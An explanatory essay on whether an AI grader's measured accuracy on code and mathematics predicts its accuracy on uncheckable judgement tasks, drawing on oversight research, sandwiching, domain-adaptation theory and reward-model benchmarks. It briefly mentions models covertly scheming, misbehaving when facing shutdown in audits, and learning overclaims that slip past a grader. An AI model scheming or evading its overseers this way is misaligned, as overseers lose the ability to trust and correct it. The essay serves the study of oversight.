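# Does an overseer's accuracy on code and mathematics predict its accuracy where answers cannot be checked?

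## What checkable tasks are meant to reveal about an overseer

Companies that build AI systems need a way to judge what those systems produce, and often the judge is another AI model. Suppose a company uses one language model to grade programs as correct or faulty, and summaries of research papers as sound or misleading. The company can measure the model's accuracy on programs by running each program against a set of tests and counting how often the grade matches the result. If 900 out of 1,000 grades match, the model's accuracy is 90%. No such tests exist for the summaries. The company can check some details, such as whether a percentage in the summary matches the one in the paper, but whether the summary draws the right conclusion is a matter of judgment, and anyone the company asks will make errors too. So the company doesn't know how many of the model's 1,000 summary grades are wrong.

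Grading the programs is a checkable task, meaning that a procedure independent of the grader settles the answer. No such procedure exists for the summaries, so grading them is a judgement task. The company would like to use the grader's 90% accuracy on programs to estimate its accuracy on summaries, which cannot be measured directly. Whether this works matters a good deal, because developers act on both sets of grades.

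### Who the overseers are and what their verdicts decide

An overseer is whoever or whatever judges an AI system's output. It can be a person, a reward model or an LLM judge. Developers train a reward model to score answers, usually from preference labels. To collect these labels, they show people two answers to the same request and record which one each person prefers. They then train the model to score the preferred answer higher. A preference label records an opinion, so it can favor the worse answer. An LLM judge is a general language model that needs no such training, only written instructions to grade an answer or choose between two.

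In training, the AI system produces answers, the overseer scores them, and the developers adjust the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the overseer passes misleading summaries as long as they sound confident, training makes the system produce more of them. A verdict that accepts a wrong or bad answer is a false approval. Jan Leike works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, at Anthropic and before that at OpenAI. In his 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he named two uses besides reward modelling. One is constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles and developers train on its judgements. The other is monitoring, in which a model watches the traffic of a system already in public use.

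Verdicts also inform decisions about safety. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes how Anthropic audits its models. An AI agent gives the model under test a scenario, such as its own imminent shutdown, and tries to draw it into misbehaving. A separate LLM judge then scores the exchange. Leike calls this the best overall measure of alignment so far, though a "very imperfect" one, and writes that it has guided the company's fixes. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was a lot more aligned than the models from that May, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November. He adds that fixed test sets and users' impressions also suggest improvement. This additional evidence is needed because the audit scores alone can't distinguish a model that behaves better from one whose bad behaviour the judge fails to notice.

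In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider a further step, in which AI agents do much of the safety research themselves. This research would end in an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Whoever accepts or rejects that estimate is also grading a research summary, but a mistake would have much more serious consequences.

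### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and the ones people judge badly

Leike places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues, drawing on his 2024 essay, describe a crisp task as one with clear criteria, where people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. In a fuzzy task, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of working out what a research paper implies, which puts the company's summaries towards the fuzzy end.

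Leike's talk gives more everyday cases: which of two replies from an assistant is better, whether a statement is true, whether an AI agent harmed somebody during a long series of actions. In 2024 he thought developers could still pay people to answer most of these well, but he expected that this would stop being possible. In January 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had made little progress on the hard cases.

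A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, but hardly anyone could write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues give that example and put writing in the same class, since people's ratings of prose are reliable enough to train a model on. They worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". A majority vote among a hundred reviewers removes most random errors but not systematic ones. If the same feature of the text misleads all hundred, they agree on the wrong answer, and adding reviewers does not help.

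*Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "fuzzy" differently. It calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because nobody can easily check whether the system reached it. By that definition, the bus photograph is barely fuzzy. The Institute's vocabulary suits the study of overseers better because it distinguishes whether criteria exist from whether people judge well without them. But the post also describes a problem that matters for testing overseers, which is that benchmarks rarely include fuzzy tasks because they are hard to grade.

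Bowkis and colleagues draw on the history of science to address how much work is hard to supervise in the Institute's sense. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light waves would travel, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. The case shows that experts can be wrong together for a long time, but it also shows experiment correcting them, and a single case can't establish how often such errors occur. Bowkis and colleagues respond that alignment research cannot count on the same correction, because if an assessment wrongly clears a dangerous model, people may learn of the error only after the model is released.

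*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often AI safety researchers agree about the quality of research proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each proposal. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 had written all of them. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, others who had scored the same pair agreed 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement over all judgements was 49% afterwards, so discussion did not help by itself, but agreement was 68% among the revised judgements that researchers marked as strongly confident. The final benchmark also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, which left 92 pairs and an estimated expert accuracy of 77%. Current AI models scored between about 41% and 60% on those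 pairs.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, and some may come from real differences over which research matters, so low agreement does not by itself show a systematic flaw. Still, asking one expert clearly does not produce an answer key for this kind of work. To get one, the team kept only the 92 pairs on which a confident researcher saw a wide difference. A judge is probably more accurate on these pairs than on the discarded ones, which a working overseer would also have to decide.

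### Carlsmith's three grades

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. He calls the easiest kind to evaluate "number-go-up" research, where the evaluator asks whether a precise metric improved, such as how well a language model predicts internet text. Normal science, such as physics and biology, takes more judgement about whether the experiment was interesting, whether the hypothesis fits the data, and what new predictions it makes. The Institute would call mathematics crisp, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because mathematicians have strong and settled ways of checking an argument. In conceptual research, evaluators have neither experiments nor formal methods to rely on when they need a verdict. They can only think about the question and argue over it, and they don't get an answer afterwards.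 His main examples are philosophy and futurism, along with some political debate.

Carlsmith considers humanity's record of evaluating normal science fairly strong, because recognised experts have come to agree on a great deal, and its record on conceptual research weak, because disagreements there persist. He bases this on his reading of history and offers no measurements. But he finds current models decent at philosophy, and he thinks conceptual research might be easier to automate than laboratory science, since feedback on it need not wait for an experiment. Questions can also become checkable over time. Researchers could once only argue about some ideas of how AI systems might deceive their developers, but they can now test some of these on real models.

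The company's program grader works in the easiest of these grades, where the number is the share of tests passed. A summary of an experimental paper belongs to normal science. Carlsmith considers a judgement that the next model is safe to release at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many separate results into one assessment of risk. The 90% comes from the grade with the best checks, but the verdicts developers would most like to vouch for belong to the other two.

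### The canary set and what it could predict

A canary set is a collection of checkable tasks on which developers score an overseer, hoping the score will indicate how reliable the overseer is on judgement tasks. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground because poisonous gas overcame the birds first. The birds were useful as a warning only because they breathed the same air as the miners.

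"How reliable" can mean several things, and the most demanding is *level*, which is how accurate the overseer is on the other work. Suppose the company wants to know whether it can use the summary grades without a person rereading them. If the overseer is also 90% accurate on summaries, about 100 of the 1,000 grades are wrong, which the company may accept. If it is 65% accurate, 350 are wrong.

A company choosing between two graders needs only *ranking*, meaning that the grader with the higher score on the canary set is also the better one on summaries. Suppose grader A scores 90% on the programs and grader B scores 80%. If A manages only 65% on summaries and B 55%, the company would still choose the better grader by comparing their canary scores.

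An *alarm* is a drop in one overseer's accuracy on checkable tasks, taken as a sign that its accuracy on uncheckable tasks may have dropped too. Suppose the grader scores 90% on programs in March and 75% in June, after the company has trained a new version of the system whose work it grades. The company might reasonably suspect that the summary grades have got worse too, and stop relying on them until someone has investigated. That could be a false alarm. Perhaps the new system writes programs in an unfamiliar style that the grader misjudges, while its summaries are no harder to judge than before. A missed alarm is worse. The grader might still score 90% on programs in June while its accuracy on summaries has fallen from 65% to 50%, which can be no better than guessing when the choice is between "sound" and "misleading". The company would then keep relying on the summary grades because it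 had seen no drop on programs.

If the canary score gave the right level for every overseer at every date, it would also give correct rankings and alarms. But a canary set could rank ten graders perfectly without showing whether the best of them is good enough to use. Nor would a perfect ranking in March guarantee that the scores reveal a decline in one grader by June, because a ranking compares different overseers at one moment, while an alarm compares one overseer with its earlier self. A study that correlates scores across many graders is therefore evidence about ranking, and applying it to alarms requires a further argument.

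### Sandwiching

More canary tasks will not show whether any of these predictions holds, because nobody can directly measure how ability carries over to a task they cannot score. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about training. Researchers partly get around the problem with sandwiching, in which they test an oversight method on questions that the experimenter can answer but the overseer cannot. The name refers to the AI system's ability, which typically lies between that of the overseer and that of the expert who holds the answers.

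In a test of this sort, experimenters might choose medical questions on which specialists agree and keep the specialists' answers to themselves. An AI system answers the questions, and people without medical training judge whether each answer is right, first unaided and then with the method under test, such as a second AI model that points out possible flaws. The experimenters then compare both sets of verdicts with the specialists' answers. If the judges' accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, the method's score is a gain of 15 percentage points. The judges cannot look up the truth, so for them this is close to a judgement task, but the experimenters can still score their verdicts.

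Leike contrasts sandwiching with what he calls outcome-based evaluation, where someone runs the code or performs the experiment and sees what happens. He thinks neither will last, because sandwiching stops working when there is no better expert left to hire, and for many questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan would get somebody hurt, nobody would want to observe the outcome. Bowkis and colleagues still recommend sandwiching, though they do not use the word, as a stand-in for research that nobody can yet grade. They also suggest using finished research projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends, so that the experimenters know the results and the model does not.

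For tasks where even the experts are unsure, Leike proposes deliberately adding a flaw to an answer of unknown quality, say by reversing one finding in a research summary. The altered version is most likely worse than the original, so an overseer that prefers it has most likely made a mistake. The experimenter can count these likely mistakes, but only for the kinds of flaw they thought to plant, and Leike warns that it is quite difficult to make planted flaws resemble natural ones.

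## The conditions under which accuracy carries over

Anyone who uses a canary set assumes that whatever makes an overseer accurate on checkable tasks also helps it on judgement tasks. A grader that finds faulty programs by following the logic line by line until a step fails can probably check the argument of a research summary in a similar way. A grader that has learned to look for common programming errors may reach the same 90% accuracy on programs, but what it has learned won't help it with summaries. Most real graders probably do some of both, and a simple statistical model shows how much the mixture matters.

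### Shared skill and domain skill

The model splits an overseer's accuracy into parts. One part, shared skill, adds the same number of points whatever the overseer is judging. Domain skill counts only for one kind of work. For the company's graders this gives:

accuracy on programs = average on programs + shared skill + program skill

accuracy on summaries = average on summaries + shared skill + summary skill

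Each skill is measured in points above or below the graders' average. A grader with a shared skill of +4 and a program skill of −1 scores three points above the average on programs. The model assumes the three skills are independent, so a grader with a high program skill is no more likely than any other to have a high summary skill.

The two accuracies are then correlated only through shared skill, and the correlation depends on how much that skill varies among graders. Variance, the square of the standard deviation (SD), measures how widely a quantity spreads, and the variances of independent parts add up. Suppose the graders' accuracies have an SD of 5 points on both kinds of work, a variance of 25. If shared skill contributes 22.5 of that and domain skill 2.5, the correlation is 22.5/25, or 0.9. If each contributes 12.5, the correlation is 0.5. When the two SDs differ, the correlation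 is the variance of shared skill divided by their product.

The correlation therefore depends on which graders are compared. Shared skill varies a great deal across thirty models ranging from tiny ones to the best on the market. It varies much less among the best five, though their domain skills may differ as much as those of the full thirty. If the SD of shared skill falls from 4.7 points to 2, the correlation falls from 0.9 to about 0.6. A company usually has to choose among the best five, so a correlation measured over all thirty overstates how much the canary set will help.

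The model also favors the conclusion that accuracy carries over, because it never produces a negative correlation. Real graders could face trade-offs, for instance if heavy training on code makes a grader worse at judging prose.

### What one canary score predicts

Suppose the company scores a large group of graders on programs. They average 85% with an SD of 5 points, and one grader scores 92%. Part of its 7-point lead probably comes from skill specific to programs, which won't help it with summaries. To predict its lead on summaries, the company multiplies the 7 points by the correlation between graders' accuracy on the two tasks, then by the SD on summaries divided by the SD on programs. If both SDs are 5 points, the expected lead is 6.3 points at a correlation of 0.9 and 3.5 points at a correlation of 0.5.

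The grader may do better or worse than expected. The SD of the remaining error is 5 × √(1 − 0.9²), or 2.2 points, if the correlation is 0.9, and 5 × √(1 − 0.5²), or 4.3 points, if it is 0.5. Without any canary score the SD would be 5 points, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only about 13%. The last column below gives the chance that this grader is better on summaries than a rival that scored 87% on programs, assuming that the skills follow a bell curve.

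| Correlation | Expected lead on summaries | SD around it | Chance of beating the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.3 points | 2.2 points | 93% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 points | 4.3 points | 66% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 points | 4.9 points | 56% |

The company has to add these leads to the graders' average accuracy on summaries, which it can't learn from the canary set. At a correlation of 0.9 and with the same program scores, it can expect its best grader to be right about 91% of the time if that average is 85%, but about 66% if the average is 60%. The company doesn't know the spread on summaries either. If the SD is 10 points instead of 5, the expected lead doubles to 12.6 points.

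Neither unknown changes the order of the graders' expected accuracies as long as the correlation is positive, so a canary set can be used to rank the graders even when it can't show how accurate each one is. But the company still needs a reason to believe the correlation is positive. Researchers can estimate the correlation by scoring many overseers in several domains that have answer keys, though they must then assume that a similar correlation holds in a domain without an answer key.

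A canary score also only estimates a grader's real accuracy on programs. With 100 programs and graders near 85%, chance alone gives each score an SD of about 3.6 points. If the SD across graders' scores is 5 points, chance accounts for about half of their variance. A correlation of 0.9 between real accuracy on programs and real accuracy on summaries then shrinks to about 0.63 between canary scores and accuracy on summaries. With 1,000 programs, it would be about 0.86. Using more programs reduces this error but does not address differences in domain skill.

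### Alarms and silences

An alarm concerns changes in a single overseer, so it needs a different calculation. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its grader has got worse at judging summaries since the last review. If it has, the program score drops far enough to trip the alarm 60% of the time. If it hasn't, the score drops that far by chance 5% of the time.

In 1,000 hypothetical reviews like this, the grader has degraded in 200, and the alarm trips in 120 of those. In the other 800 the grader is sound, and the alarm trips in 40. That makes 160 alarms, of which 120, or 75%, are real. The alarm is silent in the remaining 840, and the grader has degraded in 80 of these, about 9.5%. An alarm is therefore strong evidence that the grader has degraded, but silence only cuts the original 20% probability of degradation roughly in half.

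Repeating the test has limited value because it can't reliably detect some kinds of decline. A decline in shared skill should lower the program score, but a decline confined to summaries should not. For instance, a new version of the AI system might phrase its overclaims in a way the grader fails to notice. Suppose the alarm catches 90% of declines in shared skill and trips only by chance, 5% of the time, when the decline is confined to summaries. If it catches 60% of declines overall, about 65% of declines involve shared skill. A long run of silent tests would nearly rule those out, but it would not be evidence against the others, so the probability of degradation would never fall below about 8%.

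The check is less informative if fewer declines involve shared skill. If only a quarter do, a trip raises the probability of a decline from 20% to 57%, and no trip lowers it only to 16%. This can happen even when the correlation across graders is high, because graders may differ from one another mostly in shared skill, while whatever makes one of them worse between March and June affects only summaries. Training a system against the overseer could cause such a decline, since the system learns whatever wins approval on each kind of task.

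### A limit on the error in a new domain

A result from learning theory seems to offer the missing level, or at least a worst case for it. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) studies classifiers trained in a source domain, where labels are plentiful, and then used in a target domain, where labels are scarce. Its example is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user whose email is different. Each domain consists of a distribution, which is how often each input occurs, and a rule that gives the right label. For the company, programs are the source, summaries are the target, and the label is "sound" or "faulty".

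Apart from a term for sampling error, the bound is:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error

The source error is the share of wrong grades on programs, which is 10% for the company's grader. The divergence depends on the whole class of graders the company might have used. Any two graders in that class disagree about some share of programs and some share of summaries, and half the divergence is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair. The best joint error is the lowest sum of error rates on programs and summaries that any single grader in the class achieves.

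If the company's grader is wrong about a summary, either it disagrees with the best joint grader or the best joint grader is wrong too. The rate at which the two graders disagree about summaries is at most their rate of disagreement about programs plus half the divergence. They can disagree about a program only if one of them is wrong. Adding these up proves the bound. With a source error of 10%, a half-divergence of 15 points and a best joint error of 5%, at most 30% of the summary grades are wrong.

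The company can't fill in the last two numbers. To calculate the best joint error, it would need to know how often a grader errs on summaries, and it doesn't have the labels to measure that. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small joint error as the most relevant case, which is reasonable for spam, since users mostly agree on what spam is. A small joint error is harder to assume when the two domains have different standards, such as when a program has to pass its tests and a summary has to draw the right conclusion.

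Ben-David and colleagues prove that the divergence can be estimated from unlabelled examples if the class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of labels the class can produce. In practice, they train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better it does, the larger the estimate. Any model can tell a program from a summary, so the estimate here would be large. A class as flexible as today's language models probably also contains two graders that give the same verdict on every program and opposite verdicts on every summary. Half the divergence is then 100 points, its maximum, and the bound allows any error rate on summaries. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that the divergence may also be hard to estimate because its definition requires the largest gap over the entire class.

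Better learning methods cannot remove the need for these conditions in general. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a learner with labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples is not guaranteed to succeed unless the inputs in the two domains are similar and some classifier in the class does well on both. Both conditions are needed even when the domains share one labelling rule.

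They also examined a remedy the company might consider, giving more weight to the canary tasks that most resemble summaries. They showed that two problems can look identical in the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other. These theorems are about training a classifier, whereas the company wants to estimate the accuracy of a finished one, but it too has labels for the canary tasks and none for the summaries. The theorems rule out a guarantee that accuracy will carry over, but it may still do so.

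### Accuracy on the line

Image classifiers' accuracy on one source of images often predicted their accuracy on another. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on new images from the same source as its training data and on images from a different source. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, the points fell close to a straight line.

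One comparison tested 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on both ImageNet's own test set and a later re-creation of it. The line relating the two accuracies accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models. Another comparison used 162 models that classified satellite images from 2002 to 2013. The line relating their accuracy on those images to their accuracy in the worst-performing region on images from 2016 to 2018 accounted for 98.4% of the variation.

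The line ran off the diagonal, so a model's accuracy on the new images differed from its accuracy on the original ones. Even small differences in how researchers collected the images changed accuracy substantially. Someone who assumed that each model's accuracy would stay the same would have ranked the models correctly but misjudged how accurate they were. To correct those estimates, they would have needed to know where the line ran, which requires knowing some models' accuracy on the new images.

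Miller and colleagues also tested individual networks after every pass through the training data, and trained other models on as little as 1% of it. Both kinds of variation moved the models along the same line. This is encouraging for alarms because changes in one network's accuracy on familiar images went with predictable changes on new ones. But these changes came from varying the amount of training on the same data, which is likely to affect the skill that familiar and new images both require. The result may not apply to an overseer that loses accuracy because its work has changed.

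In several tests, the models' accuracies did not fall on the line. The task in one was to detect tumours in tissue samples, and the second test set came from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread persisted when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue, and these differences affected some models much more than others. Accuracies also departed from the line on images with some kinds of artificial corruption, including random noise.

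On photographs of wild animals, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. The first line accounted for 88% of the variation among the pretrained models, and the second for 54% among the others. If a company's graders come from different developers, a line fitted to one family of graders might likewise mispredict the accuracy of another.

All of these tests changed the images but kept the question the same. An animal's species does not depend on where the camera is, whereas a grader that moves from programs to summaries has to answer a different question. The image results show that a tight relationship can survive a change of data, but they are much weaker evidence that one would survive a change of task. Whether language-model judges show such a relationship has to be measured.

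### Validating a proxy

Fitting a line for judgement tasks would require knowing how accurate at least a few overseers are on them. Bowkis and colleagues described this difficulty in May 2026 for AI research agents that developers would train on a proxy, a related task that is easier to supervise than the true one. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. An agent that does well on the proxy may have learned a lot about what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing evaluations measure honesty badly, the agent would learn to predict bad measurements and score just as high, and nobody could tell without some other way to judge its experiments.

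Bowkis and colleagues break the case for a proxy into three claims:

1. Performance on the proxy reliably indicates performance on the true task.
2. This connection survives the move from training to real use.
3. The performance itself survives that move.

They worry less about the second and third because developers have promising techniques for maintaining performance under distribution shift, such as continuing to train on data from real use.

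Those claims are about training agents, but the company needs versions of them for its grader. The program score has to indicate the grader's accuracy on summaries. It must still do so when the grader receives a new system's work, or the alarm won't work. The grader also has to stay accurate on the new work. Continued training is less reassuring here, because training a grader on new summaries requires reliable labels for them.

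In safety research, measuring the true task directly may also be dangerous, as with Leike's question of whether an agent's plan would get somebody hurt. According to *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a post on the Alignment Forum, more direct feedback is often less safe. Researchers who choose safety rely on proxies that they measure much earlier, and must then work out what those proxies indicate.

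Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, both of which are open problems. Researchers could come to understand generalisation well enough to predict when skill on a proxy will transfer, or they could get better at evaluating the true task, for example by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. In the meantime, experiments would use the two stand-ins with known answers, sandwiching and finished research newer than the model's training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training groups of agents on several proxies and comparing how well each group does on the finished research. They add that using weaker models would make more finished research available, because their training data ends earlier.

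A company could test canary sets the same way. It might score twenty graders on programs, on mathematical proofs and on summaries of studies that later work has confirmed or overturned, then see whether the program or proof scores better predict the summary scores. These summaries stand in for today's, so how much the test reveals depends on how similar the two are. If program scores correlate at 0.9 with scores on the stand-in, and those correlate at 0.9 with scores on today's summaries, then program scores must correlate with scores on today's summaries at 0.62 or more (0.81 − 0.19). If both correlations are 0.7, the third could be zero.

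The company can measure the correlation between an overseer's accuracy on programs and its accuracy on the stand-in, but it has to assume that accuracy on the stand-in predicts accuracy on the real task. It is easier to believe that one kind of judgement predicts another than that code predicts judgement, but the assumption is untested and there are reasons to doubt it. If the stand-in is questions that experts can settle easily, it leaves out the systematically flawed judgement that defines the tasks Bowkis and colleagues worry about. If it is finished research, the weaker models that supply more test cases are also the least like the models developers want to rely on.

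When Bowkis and colleagues posted a summary on LessWrong, a commenter who works in verification and validation replied that more of the problem can be checked than they imply. Engineers can list the situations that matter, then measure how many of them a test has covered and whether the system behaved acceptably in each. The commenter conceded that this doesn't establish whether a proxy is relevant to alignment. Another commenter expected people to notice that AI-generated research is unreliable and give it less weight, so the main harm would be lost productivity rather than false confidence. That is a fair point about human behaviour, and the company could treat its summary grades with the same caution. But to give them the right weight, it would need to know roughly how often they are wrong, which again requires knowing the overseer's level of accuracy.

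Developers can also choose problems that already have usable proxies. In August 2026, Anthropic gave this as one reason for studying automated research on alignment failures such as deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Public benchmarks exist for many of these failures, whereas the company counts improving oversight itself as hard to supervise. Because the benchmarks are proxies, researchers still have to judge how well they reflect a model's behaviour in real use.

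### Will skill from checkable tasks spread?

Bowkis and colleagues contrast their argument with a more optimistic view, which they attribute to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, citing an interview from February 2026. On that view, using reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also make models good at tasks nobody can check. If the same were true of judging, a grader's accuracy on summaries would tend to rise along with its accuracy on programs.

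That interview, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, largely supports the attribution. Amodei compares reinforcement learning to the training of early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text, mostly fan fiction as he remembers it, and did not generalise well to other kinds. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. When Patel suggests that Amodei's emphasis on verification shows he doubts generalisation, Amodei denies it, saying "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't."

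He is less certain than the paper's one-sentence summary of the view implies. He puts the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and his one fundamental uncertainty about it is unverifiable tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He can imagine models mastering everything verifiable and many of their skills generalising, but not all the way. He offers no measurements when discussing unverifiable tasks, and he is talking about what models can do, which may differ from how accurately they judge.

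Bowkis and colleagues accept that models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but explain this differently from Amodei. People rate prose reliably, so a model's writing skill may come from training on those ratings and owe little to training on code. If they are right, the success won't extend to tasks where people's ratings are systematically wrong. Their explanation is plausible, but they offer no experiment that separates it from Amodei's. Developers train the same models on both human ratings and checkable tasks, so a finished model's abilities can't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on checkable tasks alone and test it on other kinds of task.

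Carlsmith gives a different reason for optimism. He counts much of alignment research as normal science, so less of it may depend on generalisation than the argument suggests, though he expects some kinds to be especially hard to evaluate. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, mostly agrees with Amodei, arguing that skills from verifiable training often work well elsewhere, "albeit less well".

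Partial spread of this kind could lead the company to overestimate its grader's accuracy on summaries. Suppose further training on code raises the grader's accuracy from 80% to 90% on programs, and from 65% to 69% on summaries. Amodei could fairly claim some generalisation, since both scores have improved, but the gap between them has grown from 15 points to 21. If the company had measured the gap with experts' help before this training and assumed it would stay the same, it would now put the grader's accuracy on summaries at 75%, 6 points too high.

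## Correlations across evaluators scored in several domains

The shared-skill model has one number that must be measured by experiment, which is the correlation across overseers between accuracy in one domain and accuracy in another. Reward-model benchmarks provide some evidence, because they score reward models on code, mathematics and ordinary conversation. The correlations between their published scores range from about −0.5 to 0.99. Most of that range comes from which evaluators are compared, and some of it from what the second score measures.

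### Scoring one evaluator on correctness and on preference

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a language model on a reward model's scores. PPE gives every evaluator a correctness score and a preference score.

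To test how well evaluators judge correctness, Frick and colleagues took questions from five tests whose answers a program can check: MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, MATH for mathematics, GPQA for science, MBPP-Plus for short programs and IFEval for following instructions. A language model answered each question 32 times, and the test's own checker marked every answer. They dropped most questions that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. From each remaining question they drew five pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, and counted how often the evaluator chose the right one. Random guessing would score 50%. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, so an evaluator can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger model.

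The preference score comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The benchmark uses 16,038 of these comparisons, covering 20 models and 6,120 people. An evaluator's score is the share of votes it agrees with, excluding ties.

Sixteen evaluators have both scores: nine reward models, three LLM judges that each appear twice with different instructions, and a baseline that favors the longer answer. The scores are low, and even the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, picks the right answer only 69% of the time and agrees with 67% of votes. Across all sixteen, the published averages correlate at about 0.5, and leaving out the length baseline hardly changes that. In the worked example, where one grader scores five points above its rival on programs, a correlation of 0.5 meant that it was also the better grader of summaries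 about two times in three.

That average combines very different results for mathematics and programming, the two subjects most likely to make up a canary set. Without the length baseline, preference accuracy correlates at about 0.6 with accuracy on MATH, but close to zero with accuracy on MBPP-Plus, the programming test. Accuracy on MATH and accuracy on MBPP-Plus correlate with each other at only about 0.1. InternLM2-7B-Reward picks the right answer on 73% of the mathematics pairs but only 44% of the programming pairs, which is worse than chance. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B is the best of the sixteen on programs, at 74%, but second from last at agreeing with voters. These figures are rough because there are only fifteen evaluators, three of them counted twice. Still, ranking these evaluators by their accuracy on code would have given almost no information about which agreed best with voters.

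Frick and colleagues also tested which score best predicts a reward model's value in training. They used nine reward models to train copies of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. Preference accuracy was the best predictor, and mathematics was the best of the correctness tests. The published averages correlate with the trained models' ratings at about 0.7 for preference and 0.6 for correctness, but nine models are too few to establish a difference between the two. The comparison also favors preference accuracy, because both that score and the trained models' ratings come from users' votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for the style of the answers, the correlations with preference fell slightly and those with correctness stayed the same.

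Scores that compare whole rankings had almost no predictive value. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with voters on only 56.6% of pairs, the lowest figure, yet it ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Errors on single answers can cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a shorter account of the same work, suggests using accuracy for ranking individual answers, as in training, and rank correlation for ranking models.

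### Where a correlation of 0.93 comes from

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher correlation. The team trained its own reward models, scored 17 of them on several benchmarks including PPE, and found that the correctness and preference scores correlated at 0.93. Taken at face value, that is close to the 0.9 at which a canary set ranks graders well.

Malik and colleagues trained three of the 17 reward models to be weak, as controls, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a set of preference labels. One of these picks the right answer 40% of the time and agrees with 36% of votes, both worse than guessing. Swapping the labels makes a reward model less accurate on everything at once, so including a few such models widens the range of both scores and raises the correlation. Among the other fourteen, the correlation is about 0.6, and preference accuracy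 ranges only from 59.5% to 63.5%.

All fourteen models derive from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and Malik and colleagues trained them on one or both of two collections of preference labels. Models trained so similarly have few ways to differ except in overall quality, so the comparison provides little evidence about graders from different developers.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on the same 26 million preference pairs, with some extra pairs for one model. The two PPE scores correlate at 0.99 across these eight, but at about 0.15 across eight other openly available reward models from several developers that the paper also lists.

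| Evaluators | Number | Correlation of correctness with preference |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues' reward models | 17 | 0.93 |
| The same without the swapped-label controls | 14 | about 0.6 |
| Frick and colleagues' evaluators | 16 | about 0.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 models | 8 | 0.99 |
| Other open reward models in Liu and colleagues | 8 | about 0.15 |
| Both groups of eight together | 16 | 0.97 |

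In the last row, the eight Skywork models score higher than the other eight on both tests. Pooling the two groups therefore makes the scores fall close to a line, even though correctness and preference were almost unrelated among the other eight models, with a correlation of 0.15. That figure is uncertain, because with only eight models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8 could produce it by chance. Those eight models also score within a few points of each other on both tests, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

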